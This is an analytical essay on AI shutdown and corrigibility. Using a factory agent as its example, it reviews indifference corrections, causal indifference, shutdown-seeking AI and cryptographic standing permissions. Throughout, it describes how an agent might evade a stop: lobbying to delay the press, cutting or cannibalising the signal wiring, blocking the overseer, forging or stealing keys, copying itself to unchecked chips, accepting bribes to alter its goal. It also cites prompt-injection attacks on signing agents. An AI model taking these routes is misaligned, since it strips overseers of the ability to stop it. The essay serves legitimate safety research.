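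- i is the signal that flows from the terminal to the compute core, the computer that chooses the agent's actions. It specifies the current goal.
- p is the value that i had one time step earlier.
- x is everything else, including the factory, the thoughts of the people in it and the terminal as a physical object.

In this model, a change of goal is a step at which i differs from p. Suppose i has been "make parts" all morning and the overseer uploads "shut down". For one step, i is "shut down" and p is still "make parts". The agent's reward for that step includes a balancing term, which is Holtman's version of the indifference correction. At the next step both are "shut down", and the agent pursues its new goal.

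The proof that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals needs a condition that Holtman calls C2. Write a for the agent's action and x′ for the state of everything else at the next step. Then for any two pairs of signal values, (i1, p1) and (i2, p2), C2 requires that

P(x′ | i1, p1, x, a) = P(x′ | i2, p2, x, a)

Once x and the agent's action are fixed, changing the signals makes no difference to what happens next in the rest of the world. The signals can affect the factory only by changing what the agent does.

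C2 can hold even if a lamp on the terminal lights up when the overseer uploads "shut down", because the lamp and the circuit that lights it both belong to x. But if a technician wired another lamp directly to the memory cell that holds i, changing i alone would change whether that lamp lights, and C2 would fail. This is why Holtman reads i and p as the digital copies that the core processes, and treats the terminal itself as part of x. A sensor inside the terminal can therefore match i perfectly without breaking C2. The agent's indifference covers only the copies, so it may still have an incentive to take the terminal apart for spare parts.

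Holtman admits that C2 is hard to put into ordinary language, and that this raises doubts about whether anyone could build a machine that matches the model cleanly. The mathematics places the compute core outside the changing world, where nothing can damage it, but a real core is a physical object, and so is the memory cell that holds i. Holtman's learning agent avoids part of this difficulty because it predicts the rest of the world from its estimate of x and its own action, never from i or p. C2 therefore holds by construction within the agent's model, and the agent stays indifferent even if a technician has attached a lamp to the wrong place.

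### Finding the button in a learned model

Critics of Holtman's approach object that nobody knows how to robustly identify an event such as "button pressed" in a world model that an agent has learned. They ask how an agent that receives only a stream of zeros and ones could distinguish worlds in which people press the button from worlds in which a rock falls on it.

Holtman replies that the agent doesn't have to tell whether a person or a rock pressed the button. Any press is meant to stop it, because Holtman doesn't trust a learned system to make that distinction in every future emergency, and accepts that a rock will occasionally stop the agent. Engineers already build agents that respond reliably to simple binary inputs. Where the world model is a black box, they can test it under the conditions it will meet and then keep those conditions from changing. In a factory, that means keeping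 the agent in and unfamiliar technology out, using physical barriers, automatic interlocks and overseers who are willing to use the off switch. Holtman doesn't expect these measures to eliminate the risk, and advises against building a system that redesigns its entire way of reasoning. Critics answer that people might not survive the tests of a very capable system, and that nobody can keep conditions from changing across the whole world.

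The reply works better for some definitions than for others. In Holtman's design, i reaches the core through its own input, so the agent never has to recognise it in a learned model. Holtman states, without proof, that the learning agent would behave the same if it always predicted that i would stay as it is. Such an agent needs no concept of a button. But the objection still applies to a designer who wants the agent to care about the button on the wall, because that designer can't use this shortcut.

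An agent can mispredict even a simple physical event, as in one of Holtman's own thought experiments. The designers surround the compute core with sensors and penalise the agent whenever anything comes within five metres. The agent paints pink polka dots on one of its robots and considers sending it in to tamper with the core. Its learning system has never observed a polka-dotted robot near the sensors and wrongly predicts only a 0.027% chance per time step of triggering the penalty, so the agent sends the robot. Holtman considers this sequence of errors unlikely, and thinks that predicting when a radar sensor will detect a robot should be easier than driving a car. The designers would still have to establish that for their particular learning system.

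In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell leave open how to ensure that the two subagents agree on what a pressed button looks like. If they disagree, their bets on the button won't resolve properly. The paper also leaves open how to make the subagents' idea of a press match the human operator's, and how to keep the match stable as the subagents learn more.

The designers also have to choose where in the chain to apply the do() operation, which sets the event by fiat. A commenter pointed out that if they apply it to the button, each subagent is certain of the button's state but not of the signal that relays it, and may want to manipulate the signal. The reply was that each subagent expects the button to favour it, so both want the signal to be accurate. The commenter thought that if the designers apply the operation to the signal instead, the subagents might copy themselves to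 other machines without the part that carries the signal, because they would be convinced that the signal would come anyway. The earlier reply doesn't help here, because it depends on the subagents caring about the button itself.

### Whether a voltage is easier to specify than a decision

A voltage is easy to specify and test. For example, "at least 20 volts across these two terminals for 50 milliseconds" leaves little room for dispute. A human decision is harder to define. If an overseer says "we should probably stop soon, unless you've nearly finished", it is unclear whether she has decided to stop. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* wanted the AI to obey decisions that people had made freely and with full information, but conceded that this is very complex to model and suggested assuming the problem was already solved. Holtman similarly argues that nobody can build a sensor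 that gives a clear signal whenever an AI manipulates people, whereas the signals from an input terminal are easy to implement.

The voltage keeps this advantage only while a circuit measures it. Holtman suggests that a friendlier terminal could accept spoken instructions such as "Fetch me some coffee". That would require a speech recogniser, and the designers would again have to worry about what counts as an instruction. The advantage also shrinks if the agent has to find the voltage in its own learned model, where "24 volts on the stop line" and "the overseer wants me to stop" would both be patterns in a large set of numbers.

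Researchers often look for such patterns with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers fitted to labelled examples. *ContactGuard* (2026) uses one to predict whether a robot's grip will fail. It trains a model to predict what will happen after the gripper closes, then freezes the model and fits a probe to its predictions. A failed grip is about as simple an event as a pressed button, so one might fit a probe for "button down" in the same way and define the agent's goal using the probe's output.

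A probe can be accurate without showing that the model has a distinct representation of the event. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) tested this on small simulated networks, using data generated from two known hidden quantities. A probe could recover both quantities almost perfectly even from untrained networks with random weights, if they were about 100 units wide. The paper also tested the reverse, measuring how much of the network's activity the two quantities explained. In wide networks, they explained about 99% after training with a penalty on large weights, but only about 20% with random weights. Six pretrained vision models showed more structure than a random network would, but fell well short of the ideal. A low score doesn't prove that a quantity is missing, since a model could represent it faithfully along a curve and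 still score low on these tests.

How the model arranges its information also matters. In *DSReg* (2026), a simple predictor trained on 64 recorded transitions had to forecast five steps ahead. Its forecasts were usable when the representation separated the physical variables, but worse than always guessing the average when the representation mixed them. Mixing could also hide corrupted transitions from a monitor, because the monitor's ordinary errors were already large.

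Probes can fail badly outside the conditions researchers fitted them in. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) uses probes to read the positions of a robot's wrist and the object it is handling. The usual accuracy score is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average. When a probe extrapolates, the score can fall so far below 0 that the researchers cut it off at −1.

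An agent that plans is likely to use a probe on states where the probe is less reliable. According to *Where World Models Break* (2026), a probe that reads ordinary states well may be less accurate on the predicted states that a search turns up. A factory agent might compare thousands of plans, using a probe to predict whether each leaves the button up or down. If its goal favours plans that leave the button up, the search will tend to select plans that the probe wrongly reads as doing so.

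## Would the system protect its shutdown signal?

A precisely defined press event is useless if nobody can cause it any more. For example, the designers might define the press as 24 volts at the input card. Over the years, the cable corrodes, the agent rewrites its own software and installs new cranes, and somebody changes the lock on the control room. The definition still holds, but the overseer may no longer be able to stop the factory.

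She depends on four things, and an agent can have a reason to protect one of them and no reason to protect another.

| What the system might protect | How the factory could lose it |
|---|---|
| The rule that the agent stops on the signal | The agent rewrites its program and leaves the rule out |
| The hardware that carries the signal | The agent uses the input card to repair a furnace |
| The machinery needed to stop safely | The new cranes can't set down their loads after a press |
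| The overseer's ability to send the signal | A parked robot blocks the way to the button |

### Why an indifferent agent neglects its brakes

Soares and colleagues prove in their Theorem 6 that the indifference correction removes any reason for the agent to stay stoppable. Suppose one action is better for the normal goal by ε if no press comes, and another is better for the shutdown goal by δ if a press does come. The agent chooses the first, however small ε is and however large δ is.

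Their example is an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. In the factory, suppose the agent writes software for new cranes. Making the cranes lower their loads and halt after a press takes time that would otherwise produce 5 parts. The shutdown goal gives 0 for a safe halt and −500 if the cranes keep swinging.

| | Cranes ignore the button | Cranes obey the button |
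|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, if no press comes | 1,000 | 995 |
| Shutdown goal, if a press comes | −500 | 0 |
| Correction added after a press | 1,500 | 995 |
| Total after a press | 1,000 | 995 |

The correction is the first row minus the second, so it fully compensates the agent for the damage the cranes do. If the damage were −5 million, the correction would grow to offset that too. The agent saves its 5 parts and leaves the cranes unresponsive.

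Soares and colleagues doubt that a small repair would fix this. An agent that cared only about parts would skip the crane software, so any agent that behaves exactly like it until the button is pressed must skip it too. The requirement to pursue the normal goal before a press therefore conflicts with the requirement to build only machines that obey the button. Someone has to decide how much output the agent should give up to stay stoppable. That amount should not be unlimited, because the agent could then use all its resources to check repeatedly that it can still shut down.

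### Putting the goal inside the world

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, argues that part of this result comes from how the agent is modeled. Soares and colleagues place the utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it, so their agent never has to protect it. Holtman stores the agent's reward function in the world, where the agent or anything else might change it. When considering such a change, the agent uses its current reward function to score what its altered successor would do. A successor with different aims usually scores worse, so the agent avoids creating one.

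Holtman's version of the indifference correction, called f_c, gives the agent a reason to keep its stopping rule, even though the agent is indifferent to whether the button is pressed. When a press comes, f_c adds what the agent could have earned from then on under its normal goal and subtracts what an agent with the original shutdown goal could earn from then on. If the agent edits its shutdown goal, its successor will score lower on the original goal after a press, but the amount subtracted stays the same, so the agent expects a loss. Holtman proves this for edits that would change the agent's behaviour, provided that a press has some chance of happening and that nothing in the world can force the reward function to change.

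The same calculation shows why the cranes remain a problem. Unresponsive cranes would hamper an agent with the original shutdown goal just as badly, so the amount subtracted falls by as much as the result does, and the agent loses nothing.

Holtman tested these designs on a simulated car factory run by an agent that predicts perfectly. In each of 25 time steps, the agent can build ten cars. An electric car is always worth 1. A petrol car is worth 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. They will press it after the sixth step unless the agent interferes. The agent can instead build nine petrol cars and use what it saves to lobby people to press the button earlier or later. Its lobbying power is the number of time steps that one round of lobbying moves the button press.

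Without a correction, the agent lobbied to delay the button press at every level of power above zero. At a power of 5, lobbying once every five steps was enough to keep people from ever pressing the button. With the correction f_c, the agent did not lobby at any of the levels shown, from 0.2 to 5, and it switched to electric cars as soon as people pressed the button.

In the paper on the input terminal, Holtman describes a world in which the incentive to lobby returns. If the factory keeps making petrol cars after people upload the new goal, they assume that something has broken, and after three steps they attack the factory and disable its petrol machinery. The attack never happens, because the agent obeys. But the correction only compensates the agent for what it would have earned by ignoring the upload, and the attack would have reduced those earnings. The compensation is then too small,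 and agents with a lobbying power between 0.4 and 0.8 lobby to delay the upload. Weaker agents gain too little by lobbying, while stronger ones could have held off the attack as well, so their compensation is large enough. Holtman finds it encouraging that the incentive disappears in powerful agents, though an agent that grows more capable may have to pass through the middle range first.

### Spare parts and safety zones

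The correction makes the agent indifferent to the press itself, but it doesn't cancel any other reason for touching the button. Holtman demonstrates this by letting the simulated agent press or disable the button at the third step. Doing either multiplies that step's output by a factor, P_f:

- If P_f is 0.99, so that tampering loses 1% of the step's output, the agent leaves the button alone.
- If P_f is exactly 1, the agent is indifferent between leaving the button alone, pressing it and disabling it.
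- If P_f is 1.01, the agent always tampers, and has no preference between pressing the button and disabling it.

An agent can gain from tampering with its stop button if the button contains useful components, as Holtman's input terminal does. Suppose a furnace sensor fails in the factory, and waiting for a replacement would mean making 40 fewer parts. The stop line's input card would work in its place, and fitting it takes as long as making one part. The agent gains 39 parts by taking the card, just as it would by taking one from another machine, but it can no longer detect a press.

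To discourage tampering, Holtman proposes building the button so that pressing or disabling it would use up a lot of resources. In one version, the agent stops when signed permission messages stop arriving, so it would have to steal or crack a key to keep going. The designers can also add a "safety zone" to the normal goal, with a negative reward as soon as any object enters the space around the agent's computer and the hardware that receives the signal. Holtman expects some loopholes to remain in the definition of the zone. For example, the receiver's power supply could be cut a hundred metres away without any object entering the zone.

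Soares and colleagues distrust penalties of this kind because, they argue, an agent penalized for blocking the button will still look for ways to block it that the penalty doesn't cover. They consider it a mistake to program a computer to run a search that will harm you if it succeeds, even if you expect it to fail. They compare the problem to a toaster that burns the bread, which nobody would fix by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

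This objection is strongest against an agent that would lose a year's production by stopping. Once f_c removes that motive, the penalty only has to outweigh incidental gains, such as the 39 parts, and the agent would rarely gain enough to justify a long search for loopholes. Holtman's zone is therefore easier to defend as an addition to the correction than on its own.

The penalty also applies to engineers who enter the zone. A technician who comes to replace a corroded connector triggers it as soon as she steps inside, so the agent has a reason to keep her out. It could lock the door or schedule a crane to stand in front of it. The designers might exempt authorised engineers, but then the agent has to recognise one, and the specification must again refer to people. If they exempt everything that the agent doesn't control, it can hire a contractor to fetch the input card. With Holtman's input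 terminal, the overseer could upload a goal without the zone before each repair, which is sensible unless the terminal itself needs repair.

A larger penalty makes the agent work harder to prevent whatever triggers it. Holtman considers a penalty of 10,000 whenever the reward function changes, and warns that too large a penalty would make the agent divert resources to elaborate defences against remote hazards, such as giant meteorites.

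### Keeping the means to stop

Holtman adds a separate term, g_c, for machinery like the cranes. In the simulation that tests it, the electric-car line will be destroyed at the tenth step unless the agent gives up one car at the third step to prevent this. The agent needs that line only after people press the button, so with f_c alone it doesn't give up the car. People press the button after the sixth step, the line is destroyed at the tenth, and the factory stands idle from then on.

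The new term, g_c, subtracts 10,000 whenever an agent with the shutdown goal could no longer earn at least 5 from the current state of the world. With this term, the agent gives up one car and keeps the line. This works because the term is part of the normal goal, so the agent counts the penalty whether or not anyone presses the button, and the correction can't cancel it. With a similar term in the factory, the agent would weigh a penalty of thousands of parts against the 5 it saves by neglecting the crane software.

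But g_c protects only what the shutdown goal measures. Holtman gives the example of an agent that builds a second agent to make only petrol engines. The shutdown goal counts finished cars, so the first agent incurs no penalty for building an engine line that nobody can stop. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer stoppable helpers anyway, because they can't be sure what they will need those helpers to do later. That is plausible for a general-purpose robot, but less so for an engine line that will do one job for twenty years.

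Holtman also discovered that an agent with both terms could cheat by building a device that inspects the agent's computer and wrecks electric-car production if it finds the bare shutdown goal there. The real computer contains only the combined reward function, so the device never actually goes off. But the amount that f_c subtracts is calculated for a hypothetical agent with the bare shutdown goal, and in that calculation the device does go off. This makes the amount smaller, which raises the real agent's utility after a press. In the simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman found the flaw while trying to complete a proof, and removed it by rewriting the correction so that the hypothetical agent's computer has the same contents as the real one.

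Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse another remedy, called causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent considers one world in which the designers' formula sets the instruction to "carry on" and another in which it sets it to "stop". It adds its expected normal utility in the first to its expected shutdown utility in the second. No action can make either world more likely, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the instruction, but it does gain by preparing for either instruction. Unresponsive cranes are now worth 1,000 − 500 = 500, and responsive ones 995 + 0 = 995, so the agent writes the software.

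The designers still have to decide how much a failed stop matters. If the shutdown goal scored swinging cranes at −1 instead of −500, ignoring the button would be worth 999 and the agent would neglect the cranes again. If it scored them at minus a billion, the agent might never finish testing the software. Soares and colleagues left open how much output to give up, and with causal indifference the designers have to settle that by choosing this number.

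### Protecting a wire is not protecting its user

Even if the stop line works perfectly, an overseer may be unable to reach the button or may not know that she should press it. Holtman imagines an agent using one of its mobile robots to restrain a person who is walking towards the input terminal. A camera system could detect this and trigger a penalty, but the robot could park in the doorway instead, and Holtman concedes that such a penalty has obvious limits.

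Carey and Everitt's model separates the user's request from the shutdown itself. The variable H represents whether she asks the AI to shut down, and S represents whether the AI and any agents it has created have shut down. The AI first makes a decision that may influence her request, and after the request it decides whether to comply. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that she never asks to stop, or end the chat on request and open a new window.

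The model has no variable for a wire. A shutdown signal would sit somewhere between her request and the AI's decision to comply. Carey and Everitt require three things of the AI and the person together:

- **Obedience.** If she requests shutdown, the AI and the agents it has created shut down with probability 1. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where 0 stands for "stop" and do() means setting the request directly.
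- **Vigilance.** She requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, her expected utility is lower if the AI continues than if it stops.
- **Caution.** Her expected utility if the AI shuts down is at least zero, where zero is a neutral level.

These conditions guarantee that the AI does her no harm on average. Whenever she should expect continuing to be worse than stopping, she asks the AI to stop, and it does. She therefore does at least as well as she would if the AI always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping is no worse than neutral.

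Caution is meant to close a loophole. A factory agent could route the town's hot water through its furnaces, so that stopping the factory would leave thousands of homes without heat. A vigilant overseer would then decide not to press the shutdown button, and the agent would have avoided shutdown without disobeying anyone.

A signal-based definition can make an agent stop once the signal arrives, without requiring any knowledge of what people want. This is only part of obedience, which also requires the agent to stop when the overseer asks. If someone has cut the cable, the overseer can request a shutdown and the agent will keep running. Obedience has then failed, even though the agent has followed its specification to stop at 24 volts.

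A definition based on a physical signal or an authenticated channel cannot capture vigilance, because vigilance depends on what the overseer knows and what is good for her. Caution also depends on what is good for her, though Carey and Everitt suggest that designers could approximate it by favouring actions with small or reversible effects. They admit that requiring caution itself is awkward, since an AI that already had her true utility function could just maximise it.

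An agent's indifference to the shutdown request doesn't make the overseer vigilant either. Carey and Everitt's results for both the standard correction and the causal version have to assume that she will be vigilant if the agent has no interest in influencing her request. But an indifferent agent may not tell her what she needs to know. If only the factory agent knows that a furnace has cracked, and reporting it would take time away from making parts, the overseer won't learn that she should press the button.

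Even an AI that meets all three conditions can manipulate people about other things. Carey and Everitt imagine one that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. She is better off on balance, so a vigilant person wouldn't shut it down.

### A separate objective for the switch

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes access to the switch an objective in its own right. The agent has five objectives: waiting for a person's approval, preserving access to the switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Each has a smaller weight than the one before it. The switch objective is

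U₂ = −|p_before − p_after|

where *p* is the agent's estimate of the probability that the switch works. The switch works if the system ends up off when the agent waits for approval and the person replies "off".

If the factory agent lowers this probability from 99% to 60%, it scores −0.39. It also scores −0.39 if it repairs a corroded cable and raises the probability from 60% to 99%, because the formula penalises change in either direction. Penalising only decreases would remove this obstacle to repairs but wouldn't give the agent a reason to make them.

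Nayebi proves that, in a game with a single round, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch's expected reliability unchanged and says only true things. But the weights on the agent's objectives are finite, which matters in a factory with many ways to interfere slightly with the switch. Suppose access to the switch has a weight of 100 and the task can add at most 1 to the agent's score. Lowering the switch's reliability by one percentage point then subtracts 1, as much as the task can add. Lowering it by a tenth of a point subtracts only 0.1, so a modest gain in output could outweigh the loss if the other objectives don't also penalize the interference.

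The probability *p* also covers only what happens after the person replies. In Nayebi's game she can always reply when the agent waits, so the model leaves out cases like a locked control room. The truthfulness objective gives her some protection against lies, but an agent can satisfy it by sending no message, so the factory agent could keep quiet about the cracked furnace. Nayebi's proof that the person benefits on average relies on Carey and Everitt's theorem, and it assumes vigilance and caution rather than ensuring them.

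Nayebi requires every new agent in a game with many rounds to inherit the same five objectives. The designers may have to learn these objectives from data, and Nayebi shows that the probability of failure stays bounded when errors in learning and planning are small. This is an advantage over results that hold only for a perfect agent, but the bound depends on how accurately the agent estimates whether the switch works.

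### An AI that wants the button pressed

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get work out of it, people have to keep it from its shutdown button. They might lock the button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer the AI access in return for completing tasks. If the AI learns to hack, it will open the safe and shut itself down instead of using the skill on people, so the button also serves as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

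This AI has reason to protect the stopping rule, the cable and the input card, since it needs them all to work. It has no reason to keep checking that it succeeded, because it can't do anything after it shuts down. An agent ordered to stay stoppable above all else might keep checking. But if this AI is operating a crane, it has no reason to set down the load before it stops. It also has reason to get around anything that keeps it from the button, including an overseer who wants it to keep working until the shift ends.

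Such an AI might do harm until people pressed its button, which is the danger behind Theorem 2 of Soares and colleagues. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the problem is less serious than it looks. An AI that tried to overpower people first would risk being blocked, so attempting to shut down directly would usually be more reliable. People who noticed the AI trying to overpower them could also let it shut down at once. That would end the danger, but it would also mean that the AI could get shut down sooner by making a credible threat than by doing its assigned work.

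It also matters whether the AI wants to shut down or only wants the button pressed. Goldstein and Robinson suggest training it with a shutdown button and rewarding each press. They acknowledge that it might come to value the pressing itself, and then disable the button's effect so that it could press without shutting down. Such an agent would want 24 volts on the line, but would have reason to disable the circuit that turns that voltage into a shutdown. They suggest that building the goal deeper into the learning process might help, for instance by making all rewards negative, so that the AI does best by ceasing to receive them.

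It also matters whether the shutdown is temporary or permanent. An AI that wanted only a temporary shutdown, perhaps because it also cared about making paperclips, might first set up cyber defences so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off.

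## What does a cryptographic key add?

Anything that puts 24 volts on the factory's stop line can imitate the button. A digital signature is much harder to forge, because producing one requires a secret number called the key. If the designers define the press as the arrival of a signed message, the specification still doesn't mention a person, but the overseer can keep the key to herself.

### How a signature works

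Small numbers are enough to show how RSA, one of the older signature schemes, works:

1. The overseer's computer generates a matching pair of keys. Suppose the secret key is 7 and the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3. She keeps the secret key and installs the public key in the factory, where anyone can read it, including the agent.
2. To sign the message "stop", her computer first reduces it to a number called a hash, say 4. It raises 4 to the power of 7, the secret key, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature, and she sends it along with the message.
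3. To verify the signature, the factory's computer hashes the message it has received and again gets 4. It raises the signature to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the same as the hash, so the signature is valid.

If someone changes the message on the way, its hash will almost certainly change too, and the two numbers won't match. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governable AI* that the channel needs no protection against tampering, since the check will detect it.

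Anyone can work out the secret key in this example, because 33 is 3 × 11 and the 7 follows from those two factors. The version called RSA-3072 uses a 925-digit number instead, and nobody has published a practical way to factor it. Newer schemes rely on other mathematical problems, but they also have a public key for checking signatures and a secret key that should be infeasible to derive from it.

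*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) uses signatures to keep robots to the missions that people have approved. The same instruction always produces the same string of bytes, and the signed message names the robot it is for. Without the robot's name, a stop command that the overseer signed for a test at another factory would also work in this one.

### Old messages

A signature stays valid for as long as the factory accepts the key. If the overseer sends a signed stop command on Monday, anyone who recorded it could send the same bytes on Tuesday, and the signature would still pass the check. Engineers call this a replay, and they usually prevent it with a counter or a random challenge.

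With a counter, every message includes a higher number than the last. The factory's computer stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any message that doesn't exceed it. The stored number has to survive a power cut, or Monday's command will work again.

With a random challenge, the factory's computer sends a number it has never used before and accepts only a signed reply containing that number. This requires a two-way channel, and an overseer who wants to send a stop command must first obtain a challenge, which adds an exchange in an emergency. But a valid reply shows that she signed after the challenge was sent, whereas a counter shows only that the message is new to the factory. Chepuri and Srivastava combine single-use numbers with an expiry time in each message.

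### What a valid signature proves

If the scheme is sound and the message is fresh, a valid signature proves that someone or something with the key signed this exact message. The signer could be the overseer, a thief or a program that signs automatically. The signature would look the same if the overseer had signed under threat, and it doesn't show whether stopping is wise.

Chepuri and Srivastava make the related point that a robot system can fail even when the chance of forging a signature is negligible, because the software that wrote the mission may have picked the wrong object. In the factory, an overseer who clicks on the wrong line of a menu will likewise produce a valid order to shut down the wrong furnace.

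A valid signature does not always mean that the operator approved what was signed. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) studies AI agents that sign code and documents for their operators. A chip can hold the secret key where no software can read it, and return only signatures. But the chip signs any request that arrives through a valid session, including one that an attacker has planted in an email the agent reads. In tests without further safeguards, such attacks succeeded 18.1% of the time. The full set of safeguards reduced this to zero. However, one of them, a language model that checked whether each request matched the operator's intent, approved a substitute document in all 60 trials in which the document had a plausible name. The reliable protection came from comparing the document with one that the operator had registered in advance, or from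 asking a person.

### Stop commands and standing permissions

The overseer can use her key to sign a stop command when she wants the factory to stop. Alternatively, she can give a standing permission, in which her computer sends a signed message at regular intervals to let the factory continue, and the factory stops when the messages stop.

| What goes wrong | Signed stop command | Standing permission |
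|---|---|---|
| Someone blocks the channel | The factory keeps running after she orders a stop | The factory stops, though nobody wanted it to |
| Someone copies the key | The thief can stop the factory | The thief can keep the factory running after she withdraws permission |
| She loses the key | She can't stop the factory | The factory stops |

A signature doesn't help if the stop command never arrives, and blocking a message is much easier than forging one. A crushed cable would block the command, and an agent that wanted to avoid stopping would only have to cut the wire. Under a standing permission, the agent may run only while permission messages keep arriving. Cutting the wire would then stop it, so it would have to forge messages to keep running.

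A key adds more to a standing permission than to a stop command. The designers could build a standing permission without a key by having the factory run only while the line carries 24 volts. A broken cable would then stop the factory, but a battery connected to the line would keep it running indefinitely. A battery could not do this if the factory required fresh signed messages.

With a standing permission, any network fault can cause a false stop, and anyone who can jam the channel can halt production. Designers who want protection in both directions can combine a stop command with a standing permission, using separate keys. The command then provides speed, and the lapse of the permission stops the system if someone blocks the command.

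### Holtman's design

Holtman proposes a standing permission for an agent that already has the indifference correction, so that the agent would lose more by disabling the button than it could incidentally gain.

In this design, people run a remote operations centre that periodically sends the agent a new message permitting it to keep using its normal goal. The centre signs each message with a secret key that the agent doesn't have, and a process inside the agent's computer checks the messages. If they stop arriving, this counts as a press under the agent's goal, and the agent switches to its shutdown goal. People press the button by telling the centre to stop sending messages.

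The agent protects this checking process for the same reason it protects the rest of its reward function. A successor that ignored missing messages would score badly under the agent's current goal.

The agent could get round this by building a fake centre, because under its goal the button counts as unpressed as long as valid messages keep arriving. It would have to crack the encryption, which Holtman considers theoretically possible but thinks would take a lot of resources, or attack the real centre and steal the key. An agent with the correction gains nothing from avoiding the press, so it has no reason to do either. Physical, digital and institutional security at the centre can make stealing the key even harder.

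The incentive to protect the check has limits, which Holtman measures in the simulated car factory. A creature called the Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it will delete the correction from its reward function. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then lobbies to delay the button press. If Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, bribing the agent takes just over 5,000 cars, since each car is worth 2. A larger penalty would make the agent harder to bribe but easier to blackmail. Someone who threatened to alter its reward function unless it handed over two cars would get them, even if the threat wasn't very credible. Holtman also imagines an Unstoppable Weasel that chews through the wiring of the agent's computer and scrambles its reward function, and no agent can be corrigible in a world with such a weasel, however good its cryptography.

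At one message a minute, the centre signs 1,440 messages a day, and no overseer will approve each one. A valid permission therefore shows only that nobody has told the centre to stop. If all the overseers were locked out of the building, the centre would keep signing. The designers could require a person to renew the centre's authority at the start of each shift. This would put a human decision back into the system, though still not into the agent's specification.

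### How long the factory runs after the messages stop

Suppose the centre sends one message a minute, and the factory stops after missing three in a row. If the last valid message arrives at noon, the next three are due at 12:01, 12:02 and 12:03, and the factory stops at 12:03 when the third fails to arrive. An overseer who silences the centre waits between two and three minutes for the factory to stop, depending on how recently the centre sent a message.

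Now suppose that the network loses each message independently with probability 0.001. The chance of losing three particular messages in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the factory can expect about 0.0005 false stops a year, or one every 1,900 years. The designers can trade delay against false stops by changing how many losses they allow:

| Consecutive losses before a stop | Longest run after the last valid message | Expected false stops a year |
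|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 seconds | 526 |
| 2 | 120 seconds | 0.5 |
| 3 | 180 seconds | 0.0005 |

They could also send messages more often. If they sent one every ten seconds and stopped the factory after three losses, it would halt within 30 seconds, and the same calculation gives only 0.003 false stops a year.

These figures depend heavily on messages being lost independently. Real networks tend to lose them in clusters, because a failed router drops every message until somebody restarts it. If a router fails for four minutes once a year, the factory has one false stop a year, about 1,900 times the calculated rate. Sending messages more often would make this worse, since a 30-second outage would then be enough to stop the factory. The one-in-a-billion figure also doesn't cover deliberate jamming, because an attacker who can block the channel for three minutes can stop the factory whenever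 they like.

Delaying messages can also keep the factory running after the overseer silences the centre. If the factory relies on a counter alone, someone who controls the channel can hold messages back and release them at intervals of just under three minutes. In an hour, the centre sends 60 messages and the factory receives about 20, which is enough to keep it running. Once the centre is silenced, the 40 stored messages could keep the factory going for another two hours, and none of them would be a replay. An expiry time in each message prevents this. If messages expire a minute after the centre signs them, holding one back gains a minute at most.

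### A check the agent doesn't control

Holtman's check depends on the agent having the right goal. If the designers have made a mistake in the goal, or if training never instilled it properly, the agent may have no reason to preserve the check. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, would put such checks into the chips instead. They want chips that run only programs with a machine-checkable proof that they meet a specification, and they sketch several ways to use them:

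- Under "mortal AI", a program has a built-in expiry date, after which the chip won't run it. The chip contains its own clock.
- With a "crypto drip", an idea they credit to Anthony Aguirre, a chip needs a steady supply of digital tokens to keep operating. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its chips. The tokens then amount to an operating licence for each chip.
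- If the tokens expire quickly, the issuer can shut down every system that depends on them by halting the supply. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to dangerous bacteria that scientists breed to need a rare chemical, so that they die if they escape from the laboratory.

The drip gives an agent standing permission to run and forces it to stop when that permission ends. This works even if the agent's goal is faulty, but the agent can't first lower a crane's load, for example. If staying on serves the agent's goal, it also has a reason to copy itself to chips that don't need tokens. The scheme therefore requires almost all powerful chips to have the check, and Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global industry standard. They describe a research programme and list the hardware itself among the problems still to solve. They suggest that a chip could erase its keys when it detects tampering, but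 acknowledge that an attacker might trigger this on purpose to disable the machine.

Wang and colleagues put a separate device between the AI and the machinery, without changing the AI's own chips. In their example of a self-driving car, the AI can't control the steering or brakes directly. It sends each command to the device, which checks it against a set of rules. If the command breaks a rule, the device substitutes a safe command or does nothing. Officials write the rules and sign them on an offline terminal, using a key that never leaves a chip in a USB stick. The device loads only rules with a valid signature.

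This arrangement suits a factory well. For example, if no valid permission has arrived for three minutes, the device could ignore the agent and lower every load to the floor. The cranes would then stop safely without the agent's help. A copy of the agent on someone else's computer couldn't move them either, though it could still do harm elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues tested a prototype on route planning across grids with blocked squares, using GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. On 7 × 7 grids, the model succeeded 10% of the time alone and 100% when the device rejected illegal moves and prompted the model for new ones. The device also rejected altered rules and blocked another program from reaching the controls. These tests show that the parts work, but none involved a capable AI trying to bypass them.

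For that case, Wang and colleagues rely on a proof, which they say holds even against an AI of unlimited intelligence. The proof assumes that people can write adequate rules and that the AI attacks only through software and networks. Their example of an attack this excludes is a robot soldering the AI's output directly to the controls. Excluding such attacks may be reasonable for a car, but a factory agent has robots and quite possibly the tools to do this.

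### Could the agent get the key?

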